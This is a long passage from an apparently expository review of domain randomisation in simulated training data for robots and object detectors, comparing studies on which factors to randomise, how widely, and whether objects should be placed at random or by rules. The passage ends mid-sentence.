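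*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026), a review, suggests that a few real photographs make such a difference because they may correct shortcuts that a detector has learned from the renderings, such as relying on a rendering flaw that happens to mark the target. *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* (2026), a review of factory applications, similarly recommends combining randomised variation with enough real images to represent the conditions in which the model will be used.

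Real photographs may also restore useful cues that randomisation has removed. In the earlier two-lamp example, adding photographs of real signals would make hue informative again, much as ordinary photographs kept texture useful in the experiment by Geirhos and colleagues. The pallet and scratch comparisons measured overall accuracy, so they cannot show whether real photographs helped by restoring cues or by correcting shortcuts.

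### How strong is the evidence?

He and Xu assessed how well robotics papers support their claims about transfer, including transfer from simulation to reality. They took one claim from each of 185 papers and graded the evidence behind it from E0 to E4. An E0 claim rests on a demonstration with no comparison. At E1, researchers compare their system with results from elsewhere, and at E2, with an alternative they ran themselves but which differed in several ways. At E3, the conditions compared must differ only in what is transferred, such as the training data or the learned controller. E4 also requires researchers to report the number of trials or training runs and a measure of how much the results varied.

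Of the 185 claims, 145 reached at least E3, but only 15 reached E4. For most claims, researchers had tested the right contrast but had not shown how much the result might change if they repeated the test. Of the 43 claims about simulation and reality, 34 reached at least E3 and only 3 reached E4. Two of those three concerned robot hands that turn objects in their fingers, and the third concerned drone racing.

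The difference between the grades matters for some well-known results. He and Xu describe a robotic grasping system that learned to convert randomised images into a plain, standard view. It grasped real objects in 70% of attempts with no real-world training, and in 91% after training on 5,000 real grasps, which was comparable to a system trained on 580,000. The claim that this method needs over 99% fewer real grasps received an E1 because the two systems came from different papers and had different resources.

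Tobin and colleagues' study received an E3 for its ablations. Its tables give a range around each average error, but this appears to describe variation between photographs, not between repeated training runs. Sadeghi and Levine's drone study received an E2. That seems harsh, since one of its tests on still images changed only textures and lighting, although they did not repeat that comparison in flight.

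He and Xu did not grade the door-opening study, but they gave an E2 to a cloth-handling study with the same weakness. Its researchers varied the randomisation only in simulation, then tested the robot in the real world without a comparison.

He and Xu found no independent replication of any of the 185 claims among the papers they had collected by July 2026, though replications may exist elsewhere or have appeared since. They count a study as a replication only if it shares no authors with the original and repeats the same comparison under closely similar conditions. They treat results from new tasks or robots only as supporting evidence, so the door study supports the idea that varied colours and lighting help, but does not replicate the table-top result.

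The grades have limits. One person did most of the grading, on papers that He and Xu selected rather than sampled at random. A high grade does not mean a large effect or a realistic test, and He and Xu point out that an E3 experiment on a real robot can be more useful than an E4 experiment in simulation. Their survey excludes autonomous driving, so the grades do not cover traffic signals or road surfaces, where colour and texture can determine the right answer.

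## Which factors are worth randomising, and how widely?

In the largest comparison on a real robot, varying the table height and camera position helped more than varying how the scene looked. Studies of other tasks rank the factors differently, largely because the tasks and tests had different requirements. Wider ranges tend to help on real images, but they slow training and can reduce precision.

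### One factor at a time

Jin and colleagues chose five tasks for a two-armed robot: pressing a bell, placing a cup on a coaster, hitting a block with a hammer, stacking two bowls and picking up two bottles. For each task and each choice of randomised factors, they trained a vision-language-action model on 100 simulated demonstrations. They then ran it on the real robot, 520 times for the cup and 260 times for each other task. Some trials used a plain white scene, and the rest changed one thing, such as the table covering, lighting or number of distractors. The objects' positions varied throughout.

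In the table, "all trials" is the average of the five tasks' success rates. Each of the other columns pools the trials from all five tasks under one test condition.

| Randomised in training | All trials | Plain scene | New backgrounds | New lighting | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% | 12% | 6% | 8% | 4% |
| Distractors | 8% | 13% | 6% | 9% | 9% |
| Lighting | 13% | 22% | 11% | 17% | 6% |
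| Background | 15% | 23% | 17% | 17% | 8% |
| Camera position | 21% | 34% | 17% | 26% | 13% |
| Table height | 27% | 42% | 24% | 32% | 15% |
| All five | 38% | 51% | 38% | 45% | 25% |

Moving the simulated table up or down by as much as 3 cm raised average success from 7% to 27%. Success also rose from 12% to 42% in the plain scene, which had no unfamiliar backgrounds or clutter, so these cannot have been the main problem for the model trained without randomisation. More likely, its arm went to the wrong place. A real table and camera are never exactly where the simulator puts them. A model trained with both fixed can learn to link each spot in the picture to one arm movement, and those movements are wrong when either shifts.

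This would also explain why training with distractors helped so little, since a robot that misjudges the bell's position will miss it whether or not other objects are nearby. Distractors caused the largest drop in success of any test condition, but training with a varied table height prepared the robot for them better than training with distractors did.

Appearance still mattered in combination. Varying table height, camera position and background together gave 34%, compared with 31% when lighting replaced background and 28% when distractors did. Jin and colleagues did not test table height and camera position as a pair, so the results do not show how much each appearance factor added. Their detailed breakdown gives lower bell-pressing figures for these three combinations, but those duplicate the bottle figures and are probably a copying error.

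Randomisation did not work well for every task. With all five factors varied, the hammer task succeeded in only 12% of trials, and none of the ten training settings produced any successes when distractors were present.

Practice by trial and error brought some of the same benefit as randomisation. Jin and colleagues trained a slightly modified model on unvaried demonstrations, then let it practise in a simulator, also without variation. Its average success rate on the real robot rose from 6% to 33%, close to the 38% that the original model reached with all five factors randomised. Randomising the simulator during practice raised the rate to 43%.

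### How often to redraw the scene

In these experiments, the program drew one set of values for each demonstration and kept it throughout. When Jin and colleagues instead drew new values at every step, average success on the real robot rose from 21% to 27% for camera position and from 15% to 21% for background, but only from 13% to 14% for lighting. They kept table height and distractors fixed within each demonstration because changing them midway could disrupt the movement.

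Jin and colleagues suggest that constantly changing the background stops the model from relying on static scene details. The number of backgrounds may matter as much. Drawing one per demonstration gives 100 backgrounds, while drawing one per step gives at least 8,500, because the demonstrations average between 85 and 313 steps, depending on the task. Tobin and colleagues' detectors lost accuracy when trained with fewer than 1,000 textures.

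### Why other studies rank the factors differently

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLK*, found almost the opposite ranking. They trained a humanoid robot to walk to named objects and carry boxes, using images rendered from 3D reconstructions of a laboratory and an apartment. They tested its walking in the simulated laboratory while varying the light and the camera. The robot succeeded in 41% of trials with no randomisation in training, 48% with camera randomisation, 87% with lighting randomisation and 90% with both.

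The tasks differ in how much precision they need. The humanoid succeeded if it stopped within half a metre of its target without hitting it, so shifting its camera by at most 2 cm in training hardly matters, but a 2 cm shift could make an arm miss a bell. The humanoid's camera also sat on its head, so even its unrandomised training images showed the room from many positions, whereas Jin and colleagues' camera stayed still unless they deliberately moved it.

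Wang and colleagues also used uneven ranges. They varied the light's intensity almost fourfold and rotated it all the way round the scene, but turned the camera by at most 3 degrees. If the test disturbances were similarly uneven, lighting could cause more failures for lighting randomisation to correct. Xue and colleagues' door-opening humanoid likewise benefited from varied lighting.

Wang and colleagues ran this comparison only in simulation, but that probably does not explain the reversal, because the five factors ranked in the same order when Jin and colleagues tested their own models in simulation and on the real robot. Simulation predicted the success rate less well. With all factors randomised, the hammer task succeeded in 49% of simulated trials and 12% of real ones.

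Alghonaim and Johns (2020), in *Benchmarking Domain Randomisation for Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer*, found distractors much more useful than Jin and colleagues did. They trained networks to estimate the position and orientation of four simple shapes, then tested them on 110 real photographs per shape, with unfamiliar backgrounds and objects such as cups, books and candles. Training with distractors improved position estimates more than training with background textures did, and using both worked best.

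The camera position already varied within a 70 by 40 by 50 cm box in all their training sets, so the experiment could not show how much camera variation contributed. Their networks also started from random weights, so, like the detectors of Tobin and colleagues, they needed distractors in training to learn to tell the target from other objects. The model of Jin and colleagues was built on networks pre-trained on large image collections, so it may already have been able to tell a bell from a mug.

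Tang and Jia, in *A New Benchmark* (2023), show how much a ranking of factors can depend on the test images. They rendered objects of ten kinds with random distance, material, lighting, viewpoint and background, and trained a classifier on 120,000 images. It recognised 88% of new images rendered in the same way. They then fixed one factor at a time in the training images but left the test images fully varied. Fixing the position of the lamp lowered accuracy by only about 1 percentage point. Accuracy fell to between 50% and 80% when they fixed the material, depending on which material they used, and to between 25% and 34% when they fixed the viewpoint.

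A classifier that has seen chairs only from the front will struggle to recognise one from behind. These drops in performance therefore reflect how much the test's designers chose to vary the images along each factor, and a ranking of factors based on them may not hold for a new task. Anyone designing training data needs to know which properties will differ in use, by how much, and how large an error the task can tolerate.

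### Realistic images or varied ones?

The table-top detectors of Tobin and colleagues showed that randomisation can compensate for crude images, but better rendering still helps. Jin and colleagues randomised all five factors and changed only the quality of the renderer. Average success on the real robot was 15% with a basic renderer, 30% with simple ray tracing (which follows the paths of light through the scene) and 38% with more thorough ray tracing. They describe the last improvement as marginal, but success on the cup task rose from 23% to 41%.

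Unrealistic physics reduced success less than basic rendering did. When Jin and colleagues cut gravity to about a two-hundredth of its real strength and made every surface almost frictionless, average success fell only from 38% to 30%.

Alghonaim and Johns found a similar benefit from rendering quality when the real scene was uncluttered and its colours were known. They compared eight quality levels, with 30,000 images at each. The average error across the image plane fell from 4.4 cm at the lowest level to 0.5 cm at the highest. Adding directional lights to a scene that had none reduced the error to 1.4 cm, and better shadows and smoother edges accounted for much of the remaining improvement.

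More realistic images take longer to render. In that study, an image took 8.4 milliseconds at the lowest quality and 27.2 at the highest, so about three low-quality images could be rendered in the time needed for one high-quality image. Making a quarter of the images high-quality reduced the error markedly, but raising the share further gave no consistent gain.

Human labour can cost more than rendering. *Exploring the Sim2Real Gap using Digital Twins* (Sudhakar, Hanzelka and colleagues, 2023) reports that scanning even a small, simple object and cleaning up the model can take over a day. Artists have to repair holes, blurred textures, bumpy surfaces and shadows that the scan recorded as part of the object. The team built a matched set of real and simulated scenes to measure which of these flaws reduce a detector's accuracy, so that artists could concentrate on those.

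Realism and randomisation change the training images in different ways. A better renderer makes the shadows correct for a given lamp position, while randomisation varies the lamp's position. Jin and colleagues got their best results by using the two together, as did Alghonaim and Johns.

### What a wider range costs

A wider range is more likely to include the conditions the model will be used in, but it spreads the training images more thinly. If a program varies ten factors independently, doubling every range means the same number of images must cover a space of possible scenes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as large. A single set of weights also has to work on average across all those scenes.

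Some precision may be impossible to recover. Suppose the camera can be anywhere up to a distance *w* to the left or right of its usual place, and nothing in the image reveals where it is. An object could then be up to *w* to either side of where it appears to be. Even the best estimate has a typical error (root mean square) of

$$\frac{w}{\sqrt{3}},$$

which is about 0.6 cm when *w* is 1 cm and 2.9 cm when *w* is 5 cm. A network can avoid this loss by working out the camera's position from the rest of the scene, much as it can use the surroundings to correct for coloured light. The detectors of Tobin and colleagues must have done this to some extent, because their error on simulated images was at most 0.5 cm although the camera moved within a box 10 cm wide.

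OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) measured both the drawback and the benefit of randomisation. A network used three camera images to estimate the position and orientation of a Rubik's cube in a robot's hand. Without randomisation, its orientation estimate was off by 4.0 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones, about as bad as guessing at random. With randomisation, the error rose to 6.5 degrees on simulated images but fell to 7.8 degrees on real ones, which made the network usable in reality. Even on simulated images, the error in the cube's position fell slightly, from 3.0 to 2.6 mm.

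Tang and Jia found a similar trade-off when they added data augmentation to their randomised renderings. Their strong setting randomly cropped and resized the images and shifted their colours. They tested three kinds of network on new renderings from the same program and on real images. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

| Network | Familiar renderings, no augmentation | Familiar renderings, strong augmentation | Real images, no augmentation | Real images, strong augmentation |
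|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 98.2 | 96.3 | 25.0 | 42.8 |
| Mixer-B | 90.2 | 84.2 | 28.5 | 36.5 |
| ViT-B | 76.3 | 64.3 | 30.1 | 30.9 |

The gains and losses were far from equal, although Tang and Jia call this trade-off "a zero-sum game". ResNet-50, a convolutional network, lost 2 points on familiar images and gained 18 on real ones. ViT-B, a transformer that compares patches of an image with one another, lost 12 and gained less than 1. All three networks started from random weights, and each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance. The large differences suggest that a randomisation range that suits one network can be too wide for another.

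In the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Lee (2026) warns that a robot controller trained for a wide range of physical conditions may act cautiously even in normal ones. Lee advises measuring the important properties as accurately as practical, then randomising around the remaining uncertainty. The advice concerns physical properties such as friction and delay, but it makes sense for cameras too. For example, a team that can place its camera to within 1 cm has little reason to train for errors of 10 cm.

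The right width also depends on which cues the model should use, such as colour. Alghonaim and Johns kept each target within 10% of its estimated real colour, and their network failed when a distractor had the same colour as the target. Tobin and colleagues trained their detectors on randomly coloured targets and did not have this problem. The narrow range let the network use colour as a cue but risked making it rely on colour too much, while the wide range made colour useless as a cue.

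### Widening ranges as the model improves

Designers can let the ranges widen during training instead of fixing them in advance. OpenAI's automatic domain randomisation starts from a single unvaried scene and widens each range when the model performs well at that range's current limit.

The program repeatedly picks one factor, such as the distance of a lamp, and sets it to the upper or lower limit of its current range. It draws the other factors as usual and measures the model's performance. For the vision network, performance was the percentage of images on which every estimate met a target accuracy. Once the program has enough results for a limit, it averages them and compares the average *p* with two thresholds, *t*<sub>high</sub> and *t*<sub>low</sub>. An upper limit φ then changes by a fixed step Δ:

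$$\phi \leftarrow \begin{cases}\phi+\Delta & \text{if } p\ge t_{\text{high}}\\ \phi-\Delta & \text{if } p\le t_{\text{low}}\\ \phi & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Lower limits move in the opposite direction. Training therefore begins with easy images and gets harder only as the model improves, which saves time. In a related experiment, the team trained controllers to turn a block in the robot's hand. Controllers trained with fixed ranges took longer to learn when those ranges were wider, and a controller trained with automatically widening ranges learned much faster than any of them. The experiment mostly varied physical properties, and the team tested these controllers only in simulation.

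For vision, the automatic method did slightly better than ranges set by hand. After about 75 hours of training, the error in the cube's orientation on real images was 7.5 degrees with automatic ranges and 7.8 with manual ones. The error in the angle of the cube's top face was 13.8 degrees with automatic ranges and 15.9 with manual ones. Networks with narrower automatic ranges did worse on real images, but they had also trained for less time, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of width.

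The orientation error on simulated images rose from 5.0 degrees with the narrowest automatic ranges to 15.8 degrees with the widest, because the images were harder. A developer who chose a network by its accuracy in simulation would therefore have chosen the wrong one.

### Searching for difficult variations

Another approach is to train a second network to find the variations that confuse the model most. Zakharov, Kehl and Ilic, in *DeceptionNet* (2019), alternated between two steps. A "deception network" first adjusts an image's background, lighting, noise or shape to increase the model's error, and the model then trains on the altered image with its original label. If *T* is the model, *D* the deception network and *L* the loss, the objective is

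$$\min_{T}\;\max_{D}\;L\big(T(D(x)),\,y\big).$$

The researchers set limits on every alteration by hand, such as how strongly the network could colour the light. They then compared guided alterations with random ones inside the same limits. On real images of 11 household objects, accuracy rose from 53% with random alterations to 96% with guided ones, although the error in estimating the objects' orientation barely changed. On handwritten digits over coloured backgrounds, accuracy rose from 83% to 90%.

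They also trained a network on simulated streets and asked it to label every pixel in photographs of real ones. They scored it by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which measures how well the predicted and true areas overlap, averaged over the classes. Without alterations, the network scored 19.8%. Random alterations raised this to 22.3% and guided ones to 27.5%, though all three scores are low by later standards. For traffic lights, random alterations slightly lowered the score, from 4.0% to 3.5%, while guided ones raised it to 6.0%. The network only had to mark which pixels belonged to a traffic light, so these scores don't measure whether it could tell red from green.

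Neither method checks whether a variation changes the correct label. In the earlier two-lamp example, training accuracy was still 95% after hue was randomised. If the upper threshold for automatic widening were 90%, the program could keep widening the hue range until red and green were interchangeable. A deception network could reach the same result sooner, since turning a red lamp green while keeping the label "stop" is one of the most effective ways to increase the model's error.

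Only the limits that people set prevent randomisation from removing information the task needs. In the digit experiment, Zakharov and colleagues stopped the deception network from giving a digit the same colour as its background, because the digit would then have disappeared.

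## Should objects be placed at random?

Random placement works well for objects that are clearly visible, but it removes clues from the surroundings, which matter most when an object is small, blurred or half hidden. Rules that put cars in lanes and cups on tables keep those clues, but a model trained only on such scenes may miss an object in an unusual place. Mixing both kinds of scene is a sensible compromise. Two studies found that models trained on a mixture were at least as accurate as those trained on either kind alone, but neither study tested objects in unusual places.

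### What random placement changes

If every car in the training images is in the lower half of the picture, a detector may learn to look only there. Scattering cars across the whole picture makes position useless as a clue, so the detector has to learn what a car looks like. It should then also recognise a car lying upside down in a field.

Scattering objects also removes relations that help a network recognise cars on a real street. A real car rests on the road, so its distance determines how large it looks. It usually points along its lane, with other cars nearby, and in a parked row each car hides part of the next. In a random scene, a car may float above a beach, look bigger than a house and have a giant cone in front of it. A network trained only on such scenes cannot learn these relations.

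Tobin and colleagues lost little by placing objects at random, because a cube has no usual place on a table. The scenes also kept some structure, since the objects always rested on the table.

### Why unclear objects need context

Suppose a detector examines one patch of an image, with appearance *a* and surroundings *c*. Assume for simplicity that an object looks the same wherever it is, and that empty patches do too. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that the patch contains an object:

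$$\frac{P(\text{object}\mid a,c)}{P(\text{none}\mid a,c)}=\frac{P(a\mid\text{object})}{P(a\mid\text{none})}\times\frac{P(\text{object}\mid c)}{P(\text{none}\mid c)}.$$

The first factor on the right measures the evidence from appearance, and the second measures the evidence from context. In an invented example, a clear view of a pedestrian has an appearance factor of 1,000, while a distant blur has a factor of 3. With random placement, the training scenes contain one pedestrian for every ten empty patches, wherever the patches are. With placement by rules, they contain one for every two empty patches on the pavement and none on the road. The table shows the resulting odds, where a value above 1 means that a pedestrian is more likely than not.

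| Training scenes | Clear view, pavement | Blurred view, pavement | Clear view, road | Blurred view, road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 100 | 0.3 | 100 | 0.3 |
| Placement by rules | 500 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

On the pavement, context makes no practical difference when the pedestrian is clearly visible, but the blurred pedestrian is detected only with context. On the road, the best predictor for the rule-based scenes would reject even a clearly visible pedestrian, because no training scene had one there. A real network would probably be less strict, since much of what it learns about a pedestrian's appearance applies anywhere.

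### Cars scattered at random

Tremblay and colleagues tested random placement on cars in 2018. Their program chose up to 14 cars per scene from 36 models and placed them at random positions and angles. It added "flying distractors", such as cones, spheres, trees and pedestrians, and covered the cars and distractors with random photographs. It lit the scene with 1 to 12 lamps and set it against another random photograph.

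They trained three standard detectors on 100,000 of these images and tested them on 500 images from KITTI, a widely used set of photographs taken from a moving car. For comparison, they trained the same detectors on 2,500 images from Virtual KITTI, a realistic imitation of the KITTI streets. Two detectors had higher average precision with the random scenes (71.5 against 64.6, and 46.3 against 36.1). The most accurate, Faster R-CNN, scored slightly lower with them, at 78.1 against 79.7. Training it further on 6,000 real KITTI images raised its score to 98.5, about 2 points higher than training on real images alone.

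Varied appearance improved the results. In ablations on a version that scored 73.7, fixing the lighting lowered the score to 67.6, and leaving out random textures on the cars lowered it to 69.0. Removing the flying distractors lowered it by only about 1 point.

The test left out cars less than 40 pixels tall and those largely cut off by the edge of the picture, the cars for which context should matter most. Even so, when the detectors had to find nearly every car, those trained on random scenes raised more false alarms than those trained on Virtual KITTI. Tremblay and colleagues suggested this was because the random scenes lacked the structure of real ones, such as rows of parked cars.

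### Cars placed on roads

Much of the same team then added that structure. Prakash, Boochoon and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Domain Randomization*, drew each scene in stages:

$$p(s)\;p(g\mid s)\;\prod_i p(c_i\mid g)\;\prod_j p(o_j\mid c_i).$$

The program first picks a scenario *s* from about 20, such as a rural two-lane road. It then draws general settings *g*, including the curve of the road, the sun and the camera angle. These determine the strips *c* that make up the street, such as lanes, pavements and verges. Finally, it places each object *o* on a suitable strip. Cars go near the middle of a lane, facing along it and some distance apart, while pedestrians and cyclists go on the pavement. Under fully random placement, an object's position would not depend on the strips.

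The researchers trained Faster R-CNN on several simulated datasets and tested it on 7,500 KITTI photographs. KITTI's "easy" category contains large, visible cars. "Moderate" adds smaller and more hidden cars, and "hard" adds even more difficult ones. Predicted boxes had to overlap the true ones by at least 70%, compared with 50% in the earlier study, so the two studies' scores are not comparable.

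| Training images | Number | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 25,000 | 56.7 | 38.8 | 24.0 |
| Virtual KITTI | 21,000 | 70.3 | 53.6 | 39.9 |
| Sim 200k, from a video game | 200,000 | 68.0 | 52.6 | 42.1 |
| Structured placement | 25,000 | 77.3 | 65.6 | 52.2 |

Structured scenes scored 1.4 times as high as random ones on easy cars and 2.2 times as high on the hard set, which fits the idea that models need context to recognise unclear objects. Adding more random images did not close the gap. On a smaller sample of hard cases, training on 100,000 random images scored 25.6, while training on 1,000 structured ones scored 43.7. On the same sample, the full structured set scored 52.5, compared with 45.6 for 70,000 real photographs from another driving dataset and 88.8 for 6,000 of KITTI's own photographs.

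However, the random and structured sets differed in more than placement. The random cars were covered in photographs and stood in front of flat backgrounds, while the structured ones had ordinary paint and stood in a three-dimensional street. In an ablation, replacing the street with random photographs lowered accuracy, but removing random changes in colour saturation lowered it more.

Overly strict rules also did harm. When every car had to stay in a lane, the detector got worse at finding parked cars and cars on side streets. Using only rural scenes lowered the hard score from 52.5 to 46.0. The best results came from scenes that followed rules but still varied widely.

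NVIDIA used a similar approach to train a door detector for a walking robot. The first 500 training images had fixed lighting and the same texture on every door, and the detector scored 5% on about 1,000 real photographs. The team then varied the lighting, drew the doors' textures from 30 wood-like ones, and added handles, kick plates and frames so that the detector could rely on more than a rectangular shape. The score rose to 57%. It reached 87% with 4,000 images and further additions such as potted plants, varied floors and posters of QR codes. The team chose these changes after looking at the detector's errors on the test photographs, so the final score probably overstates how well it would do on new ones.

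### Pasting objects into photographs

Cutting objects out of real photographs and pasting them into others tests the effect of context more cleanly, because the objects stay realistic. In *Modeling Visual Context is Key to Augmenting Object Detection Datasets*, Dvornik, Mairal and Schmid (2018) trained a network to predict what was behind a blank box from the surroundings alone. They used its predictions to find suitable places for new objects, then compared this method with pasting at random. The table gives average precision for five detectors, one each for aeroplanes, bicycles, birds, boats and bottles.

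| Training photographs | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Originals | 48.7 |
| Originals, plus objects pasted at random | 48.3 |
| Originals, plus objects pasted in suitable places | 57.5 |
| Every object moved to random surroundings | 33.9 |
| Every object enlarged and pasted back in its own place | 51.6 |

The loss of context is a more likely cause of the fall to 33.9 than the unnatural edges that pasting leaves. Objects pasted back where they came from had such edges too, and they improved the result.

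Random pasting lowered the score for tables from 61.0 to 45.3 but raised it for birds from 48.8 to 55.1, perhaps because birds already appeared in many different settings. The benefit of suitable placement shrank to 1.3 points when one detector was trained on 20 categories together and so had more training data.

A longer version of the study, *On the Importance of Visual Context for Data Augmentation in Scene Understanding* (2018), only partly supports the idea that random pasting lowers scores most for small objects. With one detector, it lowered the score for small objects from 10.7 to 9.3 and barely affected large ones. With another, the score fell more for large objects (from 50.6 to 48.0) than for small ones (from 22.1 to 20.5).

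In *Simple Copy-Paste is a Strong Data Augmentation Method for Instance Segmentation*, however, random pasting improved all seven of the models that Ghiasi, Cui and colleagues (2020) compared, by an average of 1.3 points. They ignored context entirely, so giraffes could appear beside footballers. They trained for longer than Dvornik and colleagues, but random pasting also helped with shorter training, so training length does not fully explain the disagreement. In both studies, random pasting left most of the original objects in place, and the detector could still learn from their context. Dvornik and colleagues saw a severe loss only when they moved every object.

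### Layouts in recent training data

Random placement has outperformed realistic placement in some newer work. Agarwal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Centric Data Synthesis for Category-level Object Detection*, trained detectors to find toy cars, cans, snack boxes and ramen boxes in cluttered real scenes. One set of 20,000 renderings had objects floating at random in mid-air, and another had them resting on horizontal surfaces. Detectors trained on the floating objects scored 0.43, compared with 0.30 for those trained on the supported ones. They also had the best average score across scenes with different amounts of overlap between objects, although at most about a quarter of the objects' area was hidden in these scenes.

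The two sets also used different backgrounds and lighting, so placement may not explain the whole difference. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that requiring objects to rest on surfaces narrowed the range of viewing angles in the training images. A can or a toy car may also turn up almost anywhere in a house, so a detector can learn less from its surroundings than from the road around a real car. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) likewise notes that the success of pasting depends on the objects, the placement rules and the background scenes.

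Large robot datasets tend to combine placement rules with random variation. For *InternData-A1*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) generated 630,000 robot demonstrations in 227 simulated rooms. They marked the areas of each room where a robot could work and drew object positions at random within ranges chosen for each task. Ten tasks transferred directly to real robots with an average success rate above 50%, but the team did not compare this method with fully random placement.

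Learned models can also choose the layout. *Enrich the content of the image Using Context-Aware Copy Paste* (2024) uses a vision-language model to describe a photograph in a sentence, which helps select suitable objects to paste. *GOPLA* (2025), which aims to teach robots where to put things away, recombines a few rooms arranged by people into many new layouts. Fully random layouts would remove the placement patterns the robot has to learn.

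### Objects where they do not belong

Some of the most dangerous objects are out of context, such as a person lying on a motorway or a fallen load on a railway line. A detector that relies heavily on context may miss them, especially from far away, when there is most time to brake.

Placement rules can leave cases that a model needs out of its training data. Prakash and colleagues put pedestrians only on pavements, which did no harm because they were training a car detector. A pedestrian detector trained on the same scenes would have no examples of people in the road. The CARLA simulator had a milder version of this problem, since few of its pedestrians crossed the road until Riaz and colleagues changed how they moved.

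Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *When Pigs Fly*, built a test for recognising objects out of context. They rendered 15,773 images of household objects, some in normal places and others floating 25 cm above their usual support, in unlikely rooms, or at two to four times their normal size. They also designed a network that makes one prediction from the object alone, *y*<sub>t</sub>, and another that includes the context, *y*<sub>t,c</sub>. It combines them as

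$$y=p\,y_t+(1-p)\,y_{t,c},$$

where *p* is the network's estimated confidence in the first prediction. A clear view of the object can therefore overrule the context, while an unclear one leaves more weight on it. The network coped better with unusual contexts than the models they compared it with. But the researchers marked each object's position with a box, so the network did not have to notice the object in the first place, as a car's detector must.

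Context can also help a system flag objects that look out of place, such as a fire hydrant indoors. *Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues* (2022) studies this problem. Such a warning could draw attention to a load on a railway line, but only if the system had detected the load.

### Mixing structured and random scenes

A designer who needs both abilities can build most scenes by rules and place some objects at random. In the pedestrian example, placing a tenth of the pedestrians at random gives odds of 10 for a pedestrian seen clearly on the road and 1.4 for a blurred one on the pavement, so the detector finds both. It still misses a blurred pedestrian on the road, for whom the odds are only 0.03. Placing half of the pedestrians at random raises those odds to 0.15 but lowers the odds for a blurred pedestrian on the pavement to 0.9, just below the level needed for a detection.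 Mixing rule-based and random placement therefore cannot fully replace a clearer view, for instance from a better camera, or a lower threshold for raising the alarm.

*Deep Object Pose Estimation for Semantic Robotic Grasping of Household Objects* (2018) provides the most direct test of mixing random and realistic scenes. It trained a network to estimate the position and orientation of groceries. Half of the 120,000 training images showed objects at random positions among random shapes and backgrounds. The other half showed objects falling and colliding under gravity in realistic places, such as a kitchen. For a sugar box, the network trained on the mixture scored 77.0 out of 100. Even with up to a million images, the best score was 66.6 with random scenes alone and 62.9 with realistic scenes alone. Accuracy stayed about the same when the researchers kept all of one half of the mixture and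 at least 40% of the other.

Agarwal and colleagues gained much less by combining their floating and supported objects. The mixture scored 44.3%, compared with 43.6% for floating objects alone and 30.0% for supported objects alone. In both studies, the two kinds of scene also differed in ways other than placement.

Neither study measured how well the mixture worked for objects in the wrong place. The pallet experiment by Bay and colleagues suggests that this should be tested separately, because large amounts of realistic synthetic data made their detectors worse on unusual scenes.

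Random placement is also a wasteful way to prepare for such scenes, because it breaks every relation between an object and its surroundings at once. A person lying on a motorway is in an unlikely place but still rests on the ground and is the right size for the distance. A designer can therefore keep gravity and scale realistic while varying where objects appear and what is near them. Some of these scenes should show the object far away or partly hidden, because that is when the detector would otherwise rely most on context.

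## When does randomisation remove information the task needs?

Randomising a feature does harm when the feature helps to predict the right answer in the places where the model will work, and nothing else in the image gives the same information. Let *N* be the randomised feature, *R* the rest of the image and *Y* the label, as before. Losing *N* raises the lowest cross-entropy loss a classifier can reach by

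$$I(N;Y\mid R)=H(Y\mid R)-H(Y\mid R,N),$$

which is how much *N* reveals about the label beyond what *R* already does. In the two-lamp example this was a whole bit on single-lamp signals, because colour defined the answer there. Other features are only hints, such as the landscape behind an animal, which matters most when the animal is hard to see.

In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) worked out which features are safe to randomise and measured how much randomising too many hurts performance. They altered real photographs and recordings rather than simulated scenes, but designers of simulated scenes must also choose which features to randomise.

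### Four kinds of feature

Gao and colleagues sort features by whether they vary between domains and whether they predict the label across all domains. In their theory, a domain is one source of data, such as a wildlife camera, a hospital or a microphone. A model trains on some domains and must then work in others. The table applies this sorting to camera traps, which stay in one place and photograph whatever passes.

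| | Predicts the species at new cameras | Does not predict it |
|---|---|---|
| Similar at every camera | The animal's own appearance (*x*<sub>obj</sub>) | Which way the animal is facing (*x*<sub>noise</sub>) |
| Varies between cameras | Habitat, such as savanna or forest (*x*<sub>robust</sub>) | Details of the view, such as two trees or three (*x*<sub>spu</sub>) |

Habitat can help a model identify animals, even at cameras it has never seen. For example, wild African elephants do not live in Guatemalan forest. But because habitat differs from camera to camera, it looks like a nuisance factor, and it is the feature a designer is most likely to remove by mistake.

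The number of trees can also correlate with species in the training set by chance. If only a few cameras have photographed elephants and most of those cameras face three trees, a model may learn to associate three trees with elephants. The association disappears when the training set includes images from enough cameras.

### What each augmentation redraws

Generic augmentation redraws only features like the direction the animal is facing, for example by flipping the picture. Domain-invariant augmentation redraws everything that varies between domains, so both the habitat and the trees become random. Targeted augmentation redraws the misleading details and keeps the habitat. If *f* is the process that combines the features into an image, and a prime marks a fresh random draw, then

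$$A_{\text{inv}}(x)=f(x_{\text{obj}},x_{\text{noise}},x'_{\text{robust}},x'_{\text{spu}}),\qquad A_{\text{tgt}}(x)=f(x_{\text{obj}},x_{\text{noise}},x_{\text{robust}},x'_{\text{spu}}).$$

A simulator that varies everything that might differ from one site to the next comes close to domain-invariant augmentation.

### The cost in a linear model

To calculate the cost of each choice, Gao and colleagues replaced images with lists of numbers. Each domain has two sets of hidden attributes, μ<sub>robust</sub> for its habitat and μ<sub>spu</sub> for its incidental details, drawn from a normal distribution with variance τ². Every example from that domain shows these attributes with some noise of variance σ². The label is

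$$y=\beta_{\text{obj}}\cdot x_{\text{obj}}+\beta_{\text{robust}}\cdot\mu_{\text{robust}}+\varepsilon,$$

where the β terms are fixed weights and ε is unpredictable. The ratio γ² = τ²/σ² compares the differences between domains with the differences inside one. A linear regression learns to predict *y* from *D* training domains, each with unlimited examples. Its excess error is the amount by which its average squared error in new domains exceeds that of the best possible linear model.

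The three main results share the quantity

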